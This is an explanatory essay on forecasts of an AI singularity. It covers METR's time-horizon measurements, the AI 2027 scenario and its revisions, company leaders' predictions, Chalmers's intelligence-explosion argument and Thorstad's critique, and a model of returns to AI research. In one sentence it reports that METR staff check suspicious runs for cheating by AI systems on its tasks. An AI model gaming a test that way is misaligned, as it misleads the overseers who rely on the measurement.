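Vinge described a world without superhuman minds as "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Sterling told his 2004 audience that this sounded like a great description of the present, and he repeated the line in 2013. He had noticed that computer networks had grown wildly while water networks had not, and that the world faced a water shortage. In a 2026 passage about the Middle East, he remarked that Iran could not get water to its capital.

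AI companies' revenue and spending do not refute this objection. Revenue shows that people buy AI, but not that they use it well. In Sterling and Lebkowsky's *State of the World 2025* (2025), Sterling later described a more literal glut of "slop", text and pictures that people generate with AI, often to attract web-indexing programs rather than human readers. He called slop "a business practice" and did not blame the technology. Machine translation sometimes made things up, he wrote, but it never turned a text into slop, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had obviously not won his Nobel Prize for slop (Hassabis shared the 2024 chemistry prize for predicting the structures of proteins). By then AI had a business model, and Sterling disliked some of what it produced.

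But a glut today does not show that machines will never surpass people, because a glut could also come before they do. Most firms could be slow to adopt AI, as a good deal of evidence suggests they are, while the few companies that build it immediately use it to develop better versions. The absorption objection is therefore mainly a reason to expect the wider economy to change slowly, even if superhuman machines arrive by 2030.

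Sterling (2023) expected enthusiasm for AI to fade. In *IT'S HERE!*, an essay for *Newsweek*, he compared the excitement over chatbots to Mardi Gras, with the penance of Lent to follow. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, he said AI differed from other online crazes because the people building it were also on social media, sharing their software, so "mobs of volunteers" were making AI at fantastic speed. Volunteers still matter, but companies with enormous budgets build the leading systems, and more than three years later the spending has not stopped. Sterling did not say in these passages when the enthusiasm would fade, so his forecast can be put off indefinitely, like the old promise of thinking machines in thirty years.

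In January 2026 Sterling admitted that he had expected a world with fewer and fewer people but had not anticipated "people-like statistical-parrot entities" that could talk, translate and make jokes. (Critics call language models parrots because they think the models only repeat patterns in text.) He imagined societies using these systems as putty to fill the gaps where "there's nobody born next door". He added that the trend was so strange that it felt more like a collective hallucination. He also noticed that programmers who tried Claude Code were announcing that they had to stop typing software and become designers and organisers. This shift is quite close to the industrialised cognition that had worried him in 2004.

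### Would anyone notice?

Sterling did not rule out a singularity, but he thought it would be messy. People living in it would still die, and they would find most things banal and not feel "post"-anything. Different singularities would keep coming, on different schedules.

Vinge's own comparison of the coming transition to a black hole lends some support to this. Physicists expect that a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special while crossing its horizon, even though they could never return. Similarly, a future that nobody could have imagined in 1993 might feel ordinary to people who reach it one day at a time. When Sam Altman announced in July 2026 that we were now in the singularity, most people who heard him presumably carried on as usual. Clark evidently found it less banal, since he said he was struggling to "get my mind right" with living through it.

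But people can find even an enormous change banal. They got used to nuclear weapons, though the weapons remained just as destructive. Sterling's prediction also assumes that humans will survive, and Vinge thought that superhuman machines might lead to human extinction.

### Does it matter if the belief is religious?

Sterling said some people react to the singularity by passively believing in it and waiting for the "Rapture of the Nerds", a reference to some evangelical Christians' belief that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. He called the singularity an "end-of-history notion" that already looked dated, because it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. This was unfair to Vinge, whose forecast range only began in 2005.

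Lanier had described a similar creed in 2000, which he called "cybernetic totalism". Its believers expected computers to overwhelm people at some critical moment, perhaps around 2020. Apart from the comparison to a creed, he objected that software seemed to become slower and more bloated as hardware became faster. This was a reasonable complaint about the office software of 2000, but it turned out to be a poor guide to neural networks.

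The novelist Charles Stross argued in *Three Arguments Against the Singularity* (2011) that people mostly want machines that do as they are told, and that a conscious machine would raise awkward questions, such as whether switching it off was murder. He therefore expected attentive machines that served people and had no goals of their own, though he admitted he could not prove a singularity impossible. AI companies try to sell obedient assistants, as Stross foresaw. But an obedient assistant that can do AI research might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

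In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, treats hopes like Kurzweil's as an ideology of technological salvation. In the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, he recounts Kurzweil's promises of a world without poverty or disease, in which people are funnier and sexier and can live as long as they like. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) finds the same dream in the books of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, where technology frees the mind from the mortal body.

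These promises do resemble religious ones, but a belief can be comforting and still be true. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors found a peaceful world state, much like the apocalypse and paradise of a religious story. The atomic bomb arrived in 1945, though no world state has followed. A reader who had dismissed the whole book as religious fantasy would have been wrong about the bomb.

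The comparison with religion gives us a reason to discount believers' confidence. Suppose a careful expert has a 60% chance of expecting a singularity by 2030 if one is really coming, and a 20% chance if it is not. Learning that this expert expects one should triple our odds that it will happen. Someone who badly wants to live for ever might have a 90% chance of expecting it in either case, so learning of their belief should not change our odds. We should likewise discount the doubts of critics who would hate to see the world become unrecognisable. But anyone can check Kurzweil's figures for computer prices, whatever he hopes will happen.

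Becker's chapter also contains more direct evidence. In 2009 Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty. When he turned 76 in 2024, no such treatment existed. This is a good reason to doubt his other medical forecasts, whatever his motives for making them.

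## On what do the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 rest?

Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the speed and price of computers and guessed how much computing a mind needs. Most forecasters of 2025 and 2026 instead extrapolate the performance of AI systems. Their usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If time horizons keep growing at the rates seen since 2019, they will reach one year for software tasks between mid-2028 and spring 2030. Human-level AI by those dates would also require success at such tasks to carry over to nearly all other intellectual work.

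The measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley with about 30 staff. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law and reports that AI researchers and investors study the chart obsessively. As with Moore's law, no theory guarantees that the trend will continue.

### Timing people, then machines

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR first times people on each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour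 task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

The AI system then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and a program scores them. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability p that the system succeeds at a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

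The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to be how long an AI system can work by itself. The systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A system with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

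| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o3 | Released April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released September 2026 | About a working week |

These figures are not strictly comparable because METR has changed its set of tasks. The January 2026 change alone raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 137 minutes to 214. In March, METR lowered its recent figures by up to 20% after finding a mistake.

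On 20 November 2026, METR released new measurements, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) attributes it and a doubling time of 3.6 months to the news site The Information.

In its 2025 paper, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Most estimates of the recent doubling time are now around four months. METR also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Fitting a logistic curve was no use because growth had not begun to slow. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so we can't tell from the data whether there is a ceiling.

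### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. Seven doublings take 28 months at the faster pace and 49 months at the slower one. The table gives the dates for this and other task lengths, counting from March 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
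|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| A career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2033 |

The newer figures barely change this. If GPT-6 Astra could do 40-hour tasks in September 2026, task length would have to double between five and six more times to reach a working year. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in about May 2028.

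To get a date for human-level AI from the table, a forecaster has to choose a row and assume that a system that completes half of well-specified software tasks of that length can also do nearly everything else people do with their minds. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 that people were treating METR's paper as confirmation of human-level AI within five years, and took the study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The case against those forecasts has weakened, since horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend, but the general objection still holds.

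METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. If a field's time horizon is a thousandth of software's, it is ten doublings behind. Those doublings would take more than three years at four months each, or nearly six years at seven months each. Even if horizons in both fields doubled every four months, AI could do a year's programming in mid-2028 and not match people in the lagging field until late 2031.

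### AI 2027 and a curve that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027, several months before it becomes superintelligent. The group supported these dates with a model that started from METR's measurements.

The modellers started with the horizon at 80% success in early 2025, about 15 minutes. They chose the horizon an AI would need to replace the programmers at an AI company, counted the doublings in between and multiplied by the time per doubling. They shortened the result to allow for AI speeding up research. Because every input was uncertain, they ran many simulations with randomly drawn values to get a spread of dates. In a second method, they forecast when AI would master an existing set of research tasks, then added time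 for the skills those tasks leave out.

In some simulations, every doubling took equally long. In roughly as many, each took 10% less time than the one before. If the first of these shrinking doublings takes D months, infinitely many of them take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D.

With D at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent b of about 0.15.

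In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting that the shrinking doublings produce an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. We can check this. With D at 4.5 months, a system with a one-hour horizon needs 31 months to reach 2,000 hours. A system with a one-second horizon, which is 3,600 times shorter, needs only 41 months. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the two systems need 49 and 103 months. So with shrinking doublings, the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on METR's measurements. titotal also thought that the curve fitted the past poorly and that the modellers had given too little reason for using it.

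Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted several corrections but kept the faster curve. He and his colleagues had two reasons. First, a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, so later doublings may be easier for AI as well. Second, if AI ever becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

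The first reason is plausible, although nobody has tested it on projects that long. The second is correct, but it follows from the way METR measures length. Steady progress could produce an infinite horizon without an intelligence explosion, as in the exam example given for Bruce Sterling's objection. We also can't use the second reason to predict a date, because we would already have to know when AI will overtake people at the longest tasks.

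Early evidence went against the faster curve. In August 2025, when METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that a graph from *AI 2027* had the accelerating line at four hours by the end of that year. No model released in 2025 came close to four hours.

### How the forecast changed in 2026

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, which predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029, but by April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would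 need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a 4-month doubling time, lowering the required horizon by itself brings the date forward by about six months.

In August the group admitted that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added that people strongly disagree about how far the trend should bend upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They thus conceded much of titotal's case, and now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

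The forecast changed again on 10 November. Five days earlier, METR had published a study estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

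| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI provides per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

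Most of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

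In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues reasonably conclude that their model was wrong somewhere, and they list possible faults. But a result this surprising, with a margin of error this wide, is also a reason to suspect that the true speed-up is lower. They also warn that they wrote the update in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusions.

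Before the November study, the group's own comparison had suggested a later date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further.

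### What the company leaders forecast

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the word "singularity" most freely. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit". According to Xony's summary, *Sam Altman on Singularity*, he forecast systems that can figure out novel insights by 2026 and robots working in the real world possibly by 2027.

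Altman uses the term "event horizon" differently from Vinge, since he says we have already crossed it and then forecasts the next two years. He describes the singularity as a long exponential climb, which is closer to Kurzweil's view. The essay's forecast for 2026 can at least be checked. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, the forecast will look cautious.

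Elon Musk has given several dates. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and that AI's total computing would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. In July 2026 he said AI would surpass human intelligence by about 2031 (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). On 31 August he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) complained that Musk had quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027, and noted that Musk had twice ignored his offer of a million-dollar bet. The forecasts for 2025 and 2027 differ slightly, since the later one covers every digital task and excludes physical work, but Marcus is right that the earlier one failed.

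On 22 November, after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and wrote "Welcome to the singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that we still did not have cars that could drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One proof, however remarkable, does not show that AI is superior in nearly every intellectual field, though LeCun's example would not settle the matter alone either, because driving is only partly an intellectual task.

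Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work by itself for days or weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei used "the Singularity" for a view he rejected, in which AI transforms the world within seconds or days. He has since called for all the leading laboratories to slow down. If they did, the condition attached to the AI Futures forecast would no longer hold.

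His co-founder Jack Clark does use the word for his own view. In his May 2026 lecture, Clark predicted that in April 2027 people and AI together would make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize, and that by December 2028 AI systems would be able to design their own successors without help.

OpenAI has a target of building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because companies often announce goals that they expect to miss. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* compares this claim with the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar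 puzzles. Astra scored 99.9% with special software around the model and 62.7% with the test's standard software. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Use of "singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Prefers "intelligence explosion" |
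| Altman | Novel insights, then working robots | 2026 and 2027 | Already under way |
| Musk | Superhuman AI for everything digital | End of 2027 | Already here |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | For a view Amodei rejects |
| Clark | AI that designs its own successor | December 2028 | Already under way |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028, as a target | Used by Altman |

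Outsiders can rerun the AI Futures Model, but none of the company leaders has published a calculation for these dates that could be checked in the same way. The leaders see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also raise money based on what those models might become.

### Is a 50% success rate enough?

Critics object that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to useful work, because an employee who failed at half of all tasks would soon lose the job. We can estimate the horizon at a stricter standard from METR's curve. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies that β was about 0.8. On the same curve, its 99% horizon was about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately, so this figure is rough.

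However, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If that continues and also holds for higher success rates, a stricter standard only delays the forecast dates. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about two and a half doublings, or ten months at four months each. Requiring 99% instead of 50% adds about eight, which take nearly three years at the faster pace and nearly five at the slower one. A forecast of 99% success at year-long tasks should therefore be for 2031 or later.

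One could also let the system try several times. If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, seven attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, though this is only useful if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. But GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and repeated attempts don't help with those.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR needs tasks that a program can score and a newcomer can understand from written instructions, and real work is seldom like that. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR acknowledges. In the tasks, the AI does not have to deal with other people or AI systems, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and usually gets away with mistakes. He concludes that the graph provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers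 of workers. He also objects that METR's figures for how long humans take on the tasks come from a small and biased sample.

The second objection matters less for the date. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, which would delay each forecast by one doubling time. The first objection is more serious, because METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

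OpenAI's published figures for its own research work let us quantify the difference. Its AI agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If we fit METR's type of curve to these few numbers, the 50% horizon rose from a little under an hour in March to a little over two hours in October. The October figure is roughly a twentieth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

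The implied doubling time is about five months, not far from METR's trend. But at that pace, going from two hours in October 2026 to a working year would take until about the end of 2030. That date is rough because it comes from a fit to two points, but it is more than two years later than METR's tasks suggest.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts every month. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. That is a short period, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to the agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff now hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if staff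 have learned which tasks suit the agents.

Some abilities may not follow the trend. Companies train AI by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which works well for code and mathematics but less well for choosing a promising line of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations in its November tests, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one researcher was not at all sure that the human advantage in judging ideas would last.

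These results matter more for a forecast of human-level AI than another doubling on software tasks, because they concern the work to which the trend would have to extend. But we can't estimate a growth rate from one set of tests that every model failed, so we can't infer from them whether AI will lack such judgement for one year or twenty.

### Too few long tasks

The uncertainty also grows with the horizon. A test can locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it has enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, and METR had few that took people more than a day. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and that METR called the estimate "extremely noisy". The top of that interval is almost four doublings above the bottom, or 15 months of progress at the faster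 pace. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

The longer tasks in the November update should help, but METR only estimated how long people would need for them. Hiring enough experts to spend weeks or months on each task would be slow and very expensive. If AI becomes able to do year-long tasks in 2028, METR may have no direct way to measure that ability.

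### Can computing keep growing?

Forecasts that extend the trend in time horizons usually assume that the computing power used for training will keep growing too. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. In 2024 it examined whether limits on electricity, chip production and data, or delays within the hardware, would stop this growth before 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, ten thousand times as many as for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. It thought the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

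The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful. He points out that companies could expand training by trial and error very quickly because it began as a tiny part of the total computing used for training. If it accounts for 1% of the computing, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, but once it accounts for half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Ord also argues that this kind of training needs far more extra computing for a given improvement than earlier methods did.

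*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, makes a similar argument about the trend itself. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a large share of spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year.

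METR's study of Anthropic also gives Ord's critics some support. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the company's acceleration. It also saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. But computing power was still growing during this period, so the study does not show that progress could continue at the same rate without that growth.

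A slowdown would have to come soon to make much difference to a forecast for 2030. If time horizons double every four months until the end of 2027 and every eight months after that, a 2,000-hour horizon arrives in early 2029, compared with mid-2028 without the slowdown. If the slower pace had begun in March 2026, that horizon would arrive in late 2030.

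## Would AI that does AI research bring an abrupt transition?

AI systems that do AI research could help build better AI systems, which would then do better research. If this loop is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating even if companies buy no more chips and hire no more people. If it is too weak, AI will speed up research for a while, and then progress will slow again. Some published estimates of the loop's strength imply the first outcome and others the second, but most have error ranges wide enough to include both.

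Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. The copies write programs, run experiments and eventually find a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The same chips can now run 20,000 copies, and if the research has also made the model more capable, each copy does better work. The 20,000 copies then look for a way to halve the computing power again. If the second halving takes 1.5 times as much work as the first, they find it in three-quarters of the time, but if it takes three times as much work, they need 50% longer.

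Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI systems doing AI research could set off accelerating progress even without additional chips.

### Chalmers's argument

I. J. Good had asserted that an intelligence explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned this into an argument with numbered premises, which run roughly as follows:

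1. Before long, people will create AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, or before about 2040. So his argument supports the claim that an explosion would follow human-level AI, whenever that arrives, but it does not support a date near 2030.

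For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. Premise 2 rests on the observation that programmers can usually improve a program soon after they have written it. (Having babies also creates human-level intelligence, he notes, but better sex does not produce geniuses.)

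The argument for premise 3 is that a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers should be able to design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. This works only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and admitted that it might fail, for instance if each gain were much smaller than the last. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was mildly disappointed that none of 26 commentaries had concentrated on this thesis.

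He defended it with one example, Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing of importance.

Chalmers also combined the argument with faster hardware. Suppose a machine needs two years of work, measured by its own clock, to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If every successor does the same, each generation takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into four years. He accepted that the laws of physics would stop this process before that point, but thought human brains were probably far from those limits.

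### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes how fast their intelligence would grow after that. He replies to Chalmers that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Success at one favourable moment does not show that the proportionality thesis holds through dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both criticisms are sound, and the Turing example does little to support premise 3.

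Thorstad objects more generally that research gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made, and that replacing human researchers with machines would not change this. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but by the end, a given amount of research achieved only an eighteenth as much as at the start.

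The researcher Jaime Sevilla answered this in the comments on Harris (2024), *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a forum summary of the paper. He pointed out that growth can still be hyperbolic when ideas get much harder to find. The opening example shows why, since the next halving took one and a half times as much work but came sooner because there were twice as many researchers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He had listed them as one of five reasons for doubt and asked for a strong argument to overcome them. His request is reasonable, and meeting it requires figures for how quickly research gets harder and how quickly AI adds researchers.

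Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. One commenter on Harris's summary objected that researchers can often work around a shortage, for example by using algorithms that learn from less data. Another thought the argument was too broad, because bottlenecks had not stopped machines from far surpassing people at chess and Go. Those games need no laboratory or outside data, so they are poor evidence about research. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so bottlenecks of this kind could prevent an infinite explosion and still permit a very abrupt change.

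His point about physical limits applies mainly to hardware. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, but a company can improve its software without smaller ones. Thorstad suggests that algorithms might be close to their limits too, but there is little sign of that so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years, though this does not show how many more such gains remain.

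Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing need not bring exponential growth in intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing has brought only steady improvement. The same probably holds for software, since making a program a thousand times more efficient is much like having a thousand times as many chips. But if each doubling of efficiency brings an equal gain in ability, and the doublings come faster and faster, ability will also grow faster and faster. The objection therefore casts doubt on the idea that machines will become millions of times more intelligent than people, but much less on the idea that progress will accelerate.

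A singularity also doesn't have to involve a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, preferred to define the hypothesis as an economy growing more than tenfold in a decade. Thorstad is right that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but defenders can make a weaker claim that would still matter enormously.

### The condition for acceleration

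Let A be the efficiency of AI software and Q the total amount of research that anyone has put into it. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of Q. In suitable units,

A = Q^r.

To double A, researchers have to multiply Q by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Now hold the number of chips fixed, and suppose that AI does all the research at a speed proportional to A. After each doubling, the AI works twice as fast. The time for the next doubling, compared with the last, is

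2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter and growth is hyperbolic. If r is less than 1, they get longer. When the first doubling takes D months and r is above 1, infinitely many doublings take

D / (1 − 2^(1/r − 1)) months.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that r never changes.

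| Returns to research, r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to the formal infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years | About 9 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8.2 years | About 23 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 0.825 | 16% longer | 21 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 years | Never |

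Small errors in r matter because their effects compound with each doubling. At r = 1.05, each doubling takes less time than the one before and growth reaches infinity after about 31 years, whereas at r = 0.95 each doubling takes longer and growth slows down for ever.

Over a few years, however, these two cases give similar results. After four years, software is about 19 times as efficient with r = 1.05 and 14 times as efficient with r = 0.95. A forecast about 2030 therefore depends less on whether r is slightly above or below 1 than on whether it is far above 1.

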